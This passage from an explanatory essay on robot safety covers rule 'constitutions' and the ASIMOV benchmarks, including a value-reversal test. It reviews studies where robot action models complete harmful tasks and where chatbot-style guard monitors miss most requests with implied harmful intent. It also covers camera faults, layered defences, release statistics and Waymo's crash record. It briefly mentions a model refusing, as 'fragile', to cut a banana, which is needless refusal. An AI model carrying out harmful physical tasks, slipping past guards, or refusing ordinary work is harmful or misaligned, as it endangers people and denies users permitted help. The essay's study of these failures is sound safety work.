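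That solves the surgeon's problem but brings back the vagueness that makes the laws of war hard to program. Amendments also make the rules much longer. One list of 32 rules grew from about 3,000 characters to 34,000 after five rounds of amendment. The highest-scoring constitution has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before using it, but few reviewers could check one that long for contradictions.

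### What the ASIMOV scores measure

To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions based on the altered photographs, American hospital reports of injuries, and ethical dilemmas. A typical question describes a situation and an instruction, then asks whether the instruction violates the constitution or, if there is no constitution, whether it is undesirable. The score, which the team calls alignment, is the percentage of answers that match those of human judges, who labelled 1,140 answers in the test set.

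The list of 32 rules scored 68.7% before the five rounds of amendment and 80.6% afterwards. Each figure averages two tests. In one, the model answered normally. In the other, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, to test how much protection the written rules would give if the model itself had bad values.

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
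|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

Most of the improvement came in the test with reversed values. In normal use, the original 32 rules did worse than no rules, and the amended ones did better than no rules by only about three percentage points. That comparison is rough because the model without a constitution was given a vaguer question. Amending rules also does not reliably help, since ten rounds of it made Asimov's laws worse.

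A developer who trusts the underlying model may therefore gain little from a long constitution. Nine short rules written by people at the AI company Anthropic scored 86.4% in normal use, almost the same as the amended list, with about a sixtieth of the text. The team also tried 339 constitutions on these questions, so the best scores are probably partly due to luck. The main reason to use long, specific rules is that they still work when the model's own judgement has gone wrong. For instance, a model can follow a rule against leaving a fenced area without any idea of good and bad.

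Most household tasks raise no ethical question, so an average of 80.6% doesn't mean that a robot would make a mistake in one task out of five. Not all the mistakes are dangerous, either. In a live demonstration over a video call, one model objected to cutting a banana on the grounds that it was fragile.

More importantly, no robot moved in any of these tests. A robot can choose the right answer to a question and still move unsafely. Its reasoning model may correctly answer that bleach doesn't belong in a cup, but if that model mistakes a bottle of bleach for lemonade, the action model will pour the bleach. The reasoning model may also be right that a glass belongs on the shelf, but the arm may then break the glass against the shelf's edge. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research, not for deployments that require safety guarantees.

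### Noticing danger as it develops

A robot also has to notice when a safe situation is becoming dangerous. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the follow-up benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests this more directly and has three parts. In the first, models estimate from a written description how likely and how severe an injury would be. In the second, they must point to an object in a picture while respecting a particular robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. The third uses videos to test whether models understand a physical risk and how they would respond to a possible accident.

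Video is a clear improvement, because a correct answer may be useless if it comes a second too late. However, the videos show general hazards. To test whether a model could spot a household robot's own mistakes, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 438 videos for *HomeSafe-Bench*, using physical simulation and video generators. In each video, they marked the moment after which nobody could prevent the harm, and set the deadline for a useful warning 200 milliseconds earlier. Current vision-language models often missed crucial objects, judged timing poorly and struggled to work out what would cause an accident. A model with these weaknesses could score well on written questions and still fail to warn of danger in time.

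Google DeepMind has continued to publish safety results alongside its robot models. The first report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), found that constitutions improved answers to safety questions. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure.

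The reasoning model released with it made "significant gains" in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the robot stops when somebody comes close and resumes only when the area is clear. In November, Parada (2026) presented *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as Google's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

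Halting for a person is an ethical control in the full sense, since it changes what the robot does. But Google is reporting on its own models, partly with its own benchmarks, and a hospital can't tell from a higher benchmark score how often the robot will fail to stop, because estimating that requires measuring the robot's movements.

### Tasks completed unsafely

Most tests of action models record only whether the robot finished the task. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf, for example, succeeds even if its arm sweeps a salt shaker off the counter. For *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also recorded what happened during each run of existing simulated tasks. They tested 24 models on 58 tasks, 40 on a tabletop and 18 in a kitchen.

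A run was unsafe if it broke any of the limits that applied to the task. The main ones were:

- a contact force of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object
- a movement of five millimetres by an object that was not part of the task
- a tilt of 15 degrees for an object the robot was carrying
- a torque, or turning force, of 87 newton-metres at any joint.

The limits allow for the task, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

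On the tabletop, 15 models completed more than 90% of their tasks, and 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed the most kitchen tasks, at 81.9%, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Across five of the kitchen models, about half of all runs were safe whichever model was in control, even though the completion rate ranged from 43% to 82%. These results do not show that more capable models move more dangerously. In 18,000 runs that covered the tabletop tasks and the other four kitchen models, 58% of failed runs were unsafe, compared with 22% of successful ones. However, successful runs were no safer when the model was more capable, and a developer who looks only at completion will not notice this.

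"Unsafe" also covers a wide range of behaviour, from pushing a salt shaker six millimetres to slamming a bottle into a shelf with twice the permitted force. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke a limit, which suggests that the task or the limit needs changing. More worryingly, in 7.1% of tabletop runs the robot succeeded but reached at least twice an allowed limit or hit itself. The simulated scenes contained no people, so these figures are not injury rates. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

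Further training can reduce the problem. Fan and colleagues trained one model on 607 pairs of successful runs, teaching it to prefer the safe run in each pair to an unsafe one from the same starting position. On test runs of the same tasks, its share of safe runs rose from 85% to an average of 90.8%, and its completion rate fell by less than one percentage point. The model was evidently able to do the tasks more gently, but its earlier training had not favored doing so.

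### The same movement with a different meaning

A robot can stay within every force limit and still cause harm, for example by handing a knife to a baby. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *HazardArena* to test for this kind of harm. It has 51 risky scenarios, each with a safe counterpart that requires nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a hotplate in the risky one. If it does both, the researchers can rule out clumsiness as the reason it used the hotplate.

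The main test used ten pairs of safe and harmful tasks in simulation and four models, all trained only on safe tasks. As the models became better at the safe tasks, they also became better at the harmful ones. By the end of training, the most capable model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the harmful ones.

Even the 33% figure understates the problem. In 61% of the harmful runs, π0 reached a point where harm was about to happen, and many of those runs then failed because of a poor grip or a slight misalignment. A clumsy robot can therefore look safe, but it will become more dangerous as its maker improves its grip.

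Chen and colleagues repeated the test with π0 on a real arm. They used five kinds of task, ran each instruction 100 times, and used harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for the baby. The arm completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. When the task was handing objects to the baby, it completed 89% of the safe ones and 82% of the harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the model with an equal number of examples in which the arm begins to move, stops before causing harm and returns to its starting position. Harmful completions fell from 198 to 2 in 500 trials, while performance on the safe tasks hardly changed. This is the most encouraging result among the 2026 tests, but the examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and harmful versions looked alike. The model may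 have learned to avoid certain objects and phrases. If so, it could still fail on a new hazard.

Sometimes only the reason for a request is harmful, as when someone asks a robot to turn on a stove in order to burn somebody. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested two models on five simulated kitchen tasks, adding 51 harmful reasons, either implied or stated openly. One model, π0.5, completed at least 95% of the tasks whatever the harmful reason, about the same as with harmless reasons. The other failed every time the instruction included a reason, even a harmless one, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. A tester who tried only harmful requests would have mistaken these failures for caution.

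Karne and Balaji point out that models of this type produce only movements, so they cannot refuse in words. They also tested guard programs that read the instruction before the robot acts. The guards caught nearly all the openly harmful requests but at most 6% of those with implied harm, although human readers recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases. With some guards, the robot completed the task without a warning in 95% of the implied-harm runs. Developers designed these guards for chatbots, and a robot's guard probably needs to consider what an action will do and to whom.

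### When a camera fails

All these tests gave the robot clear, current pictures, but real cameras can fail, and the type of failure matters. Suh and colleagues compared a blackout, which turns the picture black, with a freeze, in which the model keeps receiving the last picture before the fault. They tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T, on 30 simulated tabletop tasks and measured physical risks on ten of them. Each robot had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist.

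Either fault in the wrist camera made π0.5 fail most of the time, so a test of task completion would treat them as similar. The movements were very different:

| Wrist camera fault from the start (π0.5) | Blackout | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 centimetres | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Pressed hard on something for at least five steps | 0% | 36.0% |
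| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 38.0% |

With a frozen picture, the arm at first moved much as normal. Its movements went wrong as the picture became more out of date, presumably because the picture did not change in response to them. A black picture is more obviously wrong than a frozen one, but blackouts were also dangerous. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, a version of π0.5 that received no information about the robot's joints dropped the object in 28.7% of runs, compared with 4% for a version that did.

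When controlling a real robot arm with working cameras, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten trials. It succeeded in nine of ten when the scene camera went black, five of ten when that camera froze, and none when the wrist camera went black or froze. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it should not have.

A fix that helps a robot complete its task can also make its movements worse. When the scene camera went black, Suh and colleagues replaced the model's representation of the black image with an average of its representations of normal images. The completion rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which the robot disturbed other objects doubled, from 6.7% to 13.3%. For an early robot working near people, it would be simpler to detect the fault and stop. Software can check whether the camera's images have new timestamps without analyzing their content.

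### Layers of defence

Each of these tests exposes a failure that the others would miss, and no single control prevents all of these failures, so developers combine controls. Google DeepMind, for example, describes its approach as "multi-layered", with traditional physical safety measures as well as AI safety methods. A reasonable design for an early robot has a model trained to refuse harmful tasks, a separate guard that checks plans and monitors what happens, and hardware limits on force and speed.

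| Failure | Model trained to refuse | Separate guard | Force and speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring bleach into a cup | Catches it if training covered similar cases | Catches it if it recognises the bleach | Miss it |
| Throwing away somebody's wallet | Caught it in tests | Missed it in tests | Miss it |
| A normal task with an implied harmful purpose | Unlikely to catch it | Usually misses it | Miss it |
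| Pressing too hard on a shelf or a hand | Misses it | Probably reacts too late | Reduce the harm |
| Moving on a frozen picture | Misses it | Misses it if it uses the same camera | Reduce the harm |

The first two layers miss different harms, which is a good reason to have both. Chen and colleagues also tested a guard, a vision-language model that could replace the robot's next movement with an instruction to hold still. It caught 77% of the harmful tasks on average, including all those involving fire, electricity or privacy, but it caught none involving property, such as throwing away valuables. Retraining the model itself eliminated that failure on the real arm.

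The averages can make the combination of retraining and the guard look better than it is. After retraining, π0 still came close to causing harm in 6% of harmful runs in simulation. If the guard missed 23% of those at random, only about 1.4% would get past both layers. But if those cases all involved property, the guard would stop none of them and the figure would stay at 6%. A developer therefore has to test the layers together on the same cases.

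False alarms limit how strict the guard can be. The same guard flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Karne and Balaji similarly found that most of their guards had to flag about a tenth of harmless instructions to catch more than half of the implied harms.

A guard must also be fast. Pu and colleagues designed one with two models. The smaller model labels video frames green, yellow or red. A red label immediately triggers a hardware stop, while a yellow label sends the case to a larger, slower model that reasons about what might happen next. To save computing power, the small model examines one frame a second while everything looks safe and five a second after it detects a possible problem. At the slower rate, an arm moving at half a metre per second could travel 50 centimetres between frames, so this guard would suit slow hazards, such as a pan left on a hob, better than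 sudden ones, such as a hand reaching across the table.

The most accurate model for monitoring a robot may not give the earliest warning of danger. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 34,912 recorded frames from robots driving around people and obstacles. Qwen was best at classifying situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, but InternVL was better at early warnings in several configurations. Because the robots' routes were prerecorded, the study could not show whether a warning would have prevented a collision.

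Force and speed limits protect against the fastest failures. In the tabletop tests by Fan and colleagues, excessive force typically lasted for a single command, about a twentieth of a second, and built up with little warning. A guard that examines five frames a second is too slow to react to that, but a limit in the motor controller is fast enough and doesn't need a camera. This matters most when the camera image freezes, because that fault can mislead both the action model and a guard that shares its camera.

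However, these limits don't account for what the robot is doing. An arm that moves slowly and gently can still pour bleach or hand someone a knife. The limits also restrict useful work, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone may be too weak to open a stiff drawer. A sudden stop can also be dangerous, because an arm that loses power may drop a hot pan and a humanoid may fall on the person it stopped to protect. The risk of falling is one reason humanoids need their own safety standards.

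## Testing the robot and deciding whether to release it

A robot with several layers of defence can still make a mistake that nobody foresaw, so its maker has to decide how much testing is enough before letting it near the public. Lin and colleagues proposed that an armed robot should first work in artificial surroundings without people, then pass a series of increasingly difficult and realistic tests, and meet civilians only at the end. They think an army may deploy it once testing indicates that its mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. They call long testing and a gradual rollout "a moral minimum".

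A few pages later, Lin and colleagues admit that testing can hardly show a robot to be free of error, partly because a battlefield is less orderly than any test site. This is compatible with their earlier passage, which asks only for confidence that the robot errs no more than a soldier does. But a test without people cannot directly measure how often a robot hurts people. They concede that an army may "paradoxically" need the first deaths to determine the level of risk.

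One suggestion is to start armed robots in "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. This would probably reveal mechanical faults and software crashes. It would reveal much less about the most important error, mistaking a civilian for a fighter, because the robot would not meet any civilians if they had all fled. If some had stayed, the robot's ability to tell them from fighters would be tested on them.

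### How many hours show that serious harm is rare

Suppose the maker of the hospital linen robot wants to show that it causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours of work. Its robots run for n hours and hurt nobody. This is encouraging, but a dangerous robot can have a lucky run. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate of r per hour, then

chance of no injury in n hours = e^(−rn)

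where e is about 2.718. By a common convention, the maker can rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, or about 3, so

95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / n

To bring the limit down to one injury per million hours, the robots need three million hours without one. A fleet of 100, working ten hours a day, would take just over eight years. A fleet of 10,000 would take 30 days, but by then the company has put 10,000 unproven robots into hospitals, which is mass release. An injury during the test does not end it, but it adds to the hours required:

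| Serious injuries during the test | Hours needed | With 100 robots | With 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 8.2 years | 30 days |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 13 years | 47 days |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 17 years | 63 days |

Robots safer than the target would often fail the test too. A robot twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a serious injury. Even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

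The formula also assumes that neither the robot nor its surroundings change. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out this assumption in similar calculations for cars. Companies update their software often, and if the assumption is applied strictly, they must start counting hours again after every update. That seems too strict for a small repair, which is unlikely to make all the earlier hours worthless. But a company that counts the hours from old versions should also count the injuries, even if it believes it has fixed their cause.

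The same calculation applies to driverless cars, with miles instead of hours. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the policy research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock started from the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher death rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

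Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under four million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. Using that level here would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. That confidence level may be enough for a component, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a car will kill no more people than a human driver would.

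### Evidence that takes less time

Testing on a closed course saves time because the team can stage rare events. Suppose the linen robot comes across a person lying on the floor once in 10,000 hours. Collecting 1,000 such encounters in hospitals would take ten million hours, but a team with a spare corridor and a dummy could stage them in two weeks. If the robot stops every time, the rule above puts its miss rate below 3 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the rate of encounters gives fewer than one collision with a person on the floor per 3.3 million hours, which meets the target for this hazard.

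The dummy is the main weakness of the test. If the team uses the same dummy in the same light for all 1,000 trials, it learns little about how the robot would respond to a patient under a dark blanket. The team can also stage only the hazards it has thought of. Official tests can have similar gaps. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) repeat an example from 2017 in which a driverless car could meet every American federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards did not cover automated driving.

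Simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous to stage even with a dummy. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second figure is more informative, because people who start fatal crashes have often been speeding or drinking, and software that does neither has an easy advantage.

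However, people had caused every crash in that set, so replaying them cannot reveal a mistake that only a machine would make. A simulator also depends on its programmers' beliefs about how pedestrians move and what a camera detects. If the robot's builders share a mistaken belief with those programmers, the robot will pass the test despite the error.

A robot with a human supervisor can work among the public sooner, because a trained person can stop it when something looks wrong. But supervision also makes the robot's record harder to interpret. A month without injuries may mean that the robot is safe or that its supervisor is good. If the supervisor steps in 50 times, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened each time, so some of the evidence still comes from a simulator. Supervisors also tend to relax as the machine improves, as Patriot crews did when they learned to trust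 their screens. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by counting only miles with no human driver, either in the car or remote. Waymo's cars can still request information from a remote worker in confusing situations, so even these miles are not entirely free of human help.

A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo divides the possible hazards into groups, sets criteria for accepting each, and assesses the evidence before release. For the linen robot, a very short version might read:

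1. The robot works only at night, in the corridors of three floors.
2. At its top speed, its soft bumper cannot seriously injure a standing adult, according to laboratory measurements.
3. It stopped for a person on the floor in all 1,000 staged trials.
4. It will therefore cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours.

Writing the argument down makes it easier to criticize. A nurse reading the second step would ask about a frail patient with a walking frame, who could fall after a gentle push. The conclusion also doesn't follow unless the list covers every way the robot could hurt someone, and this one omits scalding, blocked fire doors and trapped fingers. However, the second step does show how a developer can avoid some of the years of observation needed to establish that collisions are rare, because engineers can measure the force of a collision in an afternoon.

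The main danger is that the company writes its own safety case and usually wants to release the robot. A team with a launch date can find support for every step of the argument without looking for evidence against it. Model checking can make one step very strong, but it cannot show that the list of hazards is complete. The standard also requires judgement. Waymo, for example, aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk", and somebody has to decide which risks are reasonable. An outside reviewer whose job is to find missing hazards would help with all of these problems.

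### The case against waiting

Delay can also cost lives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the short run in most. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures:

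| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The initial 10% advantage accounts for few of the 1.1 million lives. In the first future, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, well before they do most of the driving, so most of the benefit comes from these later, much safer cars. Waiting delays the safer cars by only five years. It leads to so many more deaths mainly because people start buying driverless cars 20 years later and take decades to replace their old cars.

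The model assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because their software learns from experience. If a company could learn as much from simulation and a small supervised fleet, waiting would cost less. The result also depends on public patience. Kalra herself warns that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and she thinks the right policy probably lies between the two. (Her spouse had co-founded a company that was developing autonomous vehicles. RAND discloses this and says that it did not influence the research.)

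A more basic difficulty is that nobody would know when the cars were 10% safer. By the method in *Driving to Safety*, a fleet would have to drive about 22 billion miles to show that its death rate is 10% below the human rate, which would take 100 cars roughly 1,000 years. A company could sell cars it believed were 10% safer when they were 10% more dangerous. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A stricter threshold is safer and also easier to verify, because it takes fewer miles to detect a large difference.

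The argument for early release is much weaker for most other robots than for self-driving cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so a better driver could prevent a great deal of harm. Porters moving hospital linen cause almost no deaths. If the linen robot arrives two years late, porters will have sore backs for two more years, which matters but doesn't justify much risk to patients. If a humanoid that folds laundry is delayed, its buyers lose some free time. Armed robots are a harder case, since Lin and colleagues hope that they will commit fewer abuses than soldiers do. In each case, a developer who wants to use RAND's argument must first show how much harm the robot would prevent.

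### Better than which human?

Both RAND's looser policy and Lin and colleagues' rule for release compare the machine with an average person. Some people think the public already demands too much. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The title of Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) expresses the opposite view, that matching human drivers is too low a standard.

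The average driver is a lower safety standard than it sounds, because the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Suppose, roughly, that drunk drivers cause all of those crashes and drive very few of the miles. Sober drivers would then kill people at about 60% of the average rate, and a car that is 10% safer than average would be about one and a half times as dangerous as a sober driver. Such a car would make the streets safer when it replaces a drunk driver but more dangerous when it replaces a sober one.

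A developer can compare the robot with a competent, attentive person. Waymo does this in some collision-avoidance tests, using a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. A developer may therefore need to compare the robot both with how people actually behave and with how well a person could do the job.

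Neither comparison accounts for consent. Suppose human drivers in a town injure 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. Driverless cars replace them and injure 40 a year, 10 in cars and 30 on foot. The total has fallen by 60%, but pedestrians, who get no ride and never agreed to the risk, now suffer 50% more injuries. They have a fair complaint, and pointing out that the cars are safer overall doesn't answer it.

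Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so it would be odd for them to demand that machines pose none. They can reasonably ask that replacing drivers with machines not leave them worse off, and that the maker fix any fault it knows about, even if the machine's average safety record is good. A hospital would not excuse a linen robot for regularly hitting wheelchairs even if porters bumped into more people overall.

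Some robots, such as talking toys or machines that patrol a shopping centre to entertain customers, do a job that nobody did before. There is no average human injury rate for that job, so the right comparison is with having no robot there, and any injury the robot causes is an extra one.

### Releasing in stages

If some evidence can come only from use, the maker can at least control how quickly exposure grows. In a staged release, each step exposes more people and goes ahead only if the results of the previous step were good enough. A schedule for the linen robot, again at ten hours a day, might look like this:

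| Stage of 300 days | Robots | Hours | 95% limit if nobody is seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Second | 100 | 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Third | 1,000 | 3 million | 1 per million hours |

The company would reach its target in about two and a half years instead of eight. If the robot were very dangerous, the company would also find out while few were in use. At a true rate of one serious injury per 5,000 hours, the first ten robots would seriously injure someone about every 50 days, whereas 1,000 would injure two people a day. The schedule works only if the company hears about injuries promptly and someone has the authority to stop the fleet.

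Waymo is the best available test of this approach. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In Phoenix its cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in the first year and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo's *First million rider-only miles* (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas.

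Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over those miles than human drivers would have had, or about 180 instead of roughly 1,020. People outside the car seem to have benefited at least as much as the passengers. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, so there is no sign of the transfer of risk seen in the imaginary town.

### What Waymo compares itself with

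Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in the places where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones. Its analysts take crash data from police records and mileage from official statistics. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash in which somebody reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

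The analysts also raise the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally are not reported to the police. This adjustment is reasonable, but the estimate may not fit every city. Without the adjustment, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

Teoh and colleagues provide a check from outside Waymo, though they too had to rely on the company for its mileage. They read the official description of each driverless crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures upwards. The crashes they left out were mostly trivial bumps.

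| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Human drivers in the comparison | Weighted towards the streets that Waymo uses | Everyone in the wider urban area |
| Injury crashes, all cities | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Injury crashes, San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer |

The overall results are very similar even though the methods are very different. The gap in San Francisco is probably partly due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues' human figures include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate at the time. Their San Francisco result is also based on only five injury crashes involving a Waymo. For crashes of all severities, they found a much smaller advantage in the city, 35%.

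In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in reportable crashes had nobody inside, which explains some of the difference in injuries. But Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Its own airbags work whether or not anyone is on board, so empty cars cannot account for most of the improvement.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. The results don't show that the cars would do as well in snow or in a new country, or that another manufacturer's cars would match them.

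The effect of the staged release is harder to judge. Waymo's injury rate did not rise as it expanded. In the IIHS figures, it fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, but those rates are based on only six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024. No similar company released the same cars all at once, and other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. Good engineering might have produced much the same record on a faster schedule.

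Waymo's record in Austin shows more clearly the purpose of releasing robots in stages. By the end of 2024 its cars had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there and had two reportable crashes, a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the cars could have been much safer than people or considerably more dangerous, so sending thousands of them to the city would have been a gamble. After 21 million miles, Waymo estimated that its rate of injury crashes in Austin was 84% below the human rate.

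### What the miles say about deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

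Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths meaningfully, so it reports them together with serious injuries. Crashes causing either were 95% rarer than among human drivers. The published rates imply about three such crashes in 271 million miles, not counting any for which the company could not get a police report.

At the human rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If all three of Waymo's most serious crashes were fatal, its rate would be half the human one, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes by luck about 15% of the time. If none was fatal, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. Waymo could make its data more useful by publishing how many of the three crashes were fatal, even if it is too early for a firm conclusion.

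Waymo has driven about the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, although their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and software that never changes. It drove those miles with paying passengers on public streets, years after deciding the cars were safe enough to release.

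## Why developers release too early, and what haste does to quality

Waymo could expand slowly because its parent company, Alphabet, could pay for it. Most robot makers have less time. Suppose the maker of the linen robot has enough money for ten more months and has promised to deliver to a hospital in March. In January, the software is eight weeks late. Nobody at the company wants to sell an unsafe robot, but the staff may produce one through a series of small decisions that each seem reasonable at the time.

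### How a deadline reaches the design

Testing usually suffers most because it comes last. If programming overruns and the delivery date stays the same, the team can only cut the weeks set aside for tests. It had planned 1,000 trials with a dummy on the floor, and it now runs 200. The robot stops every time, so a manager would hear "100% success", just as if it had passed all 1,000. By the 3 / n formula, 200 successful trials put the miss rate below 15 in 1,000, which supports a claim of fewer than one collision with a person on the floor per 670,000 hours. Passing all 1,000 would have supported a claim of fewer than one per 3.3 million hours. The target was one per million, so the shorter test cannot show that the robot meets it.

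The robot also stops about 30 times a night for shadows and reflections. Improving the detector would take two months, but making it less sensitive takes a minute, and the robot then moves smoothly down the corridor while the hospital's managers watch. The engineer who does this is fixing a real fault that customers complain about, but she may also be removing the one stop in a thousand that was for a patient.

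Meanwhile, the hospital asks whether the robot could also cover the fourth floor, which has a ramp and a children's ward. A wider operating domain calls for new tests, but with a contract at stake, somebody argues that the corridors are similar enough to skip them. The remaining known faults are put off until the first software update. Most of them can probably wait, but that update will have a deadline too, so some may be put off again. Patriot's developers had also left a known fault only partly fixed when the Army took the system to war.

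Each of these cuts makes the others harder to notice. With fewer trials, the team is less likely to discover that the quieter detector misses people. If the dummy was the size of an adult, the team learned little about children even from the trials it ran.

### What early release is worth to the firm

A firm can have good financial reasons to release a robot too soon. In a made-up example, a six-month delay would cost the firm $4 million and cut the chance of a serious failure from 4% to 1%. A failure would cost the firm $50 million and everyone else, such as patients and their families, $200 million. The delay would therefore reduce the firm's expected losses from failure by $1.5 million, which is less than the delay costs, and everyone else's by $6 million.

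expected saving from waiting = fall in the chance of failure × cost of a failure

Waiting would save the firm 3% of $50 million, or $1.5 million, and would save everyone together 3% of $250 million, or $7.5 million. Because waiting would cost the firm $4 million, it releases now, although waiting would leave people as a whole $3.5 million better off.

The calculation leaves out what the hospital loses by going without the robot for six months. That loss is unlikely to reach $3.5 million for a robot that carries sheets, but it could change the result for one that saves lives, as RAND argued about driverless cars.

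The firm would choose to wait if it expected a failure to cost it more than about $133 million, because 3% of that is $4 million. Several arrangements could raise its costs that far:

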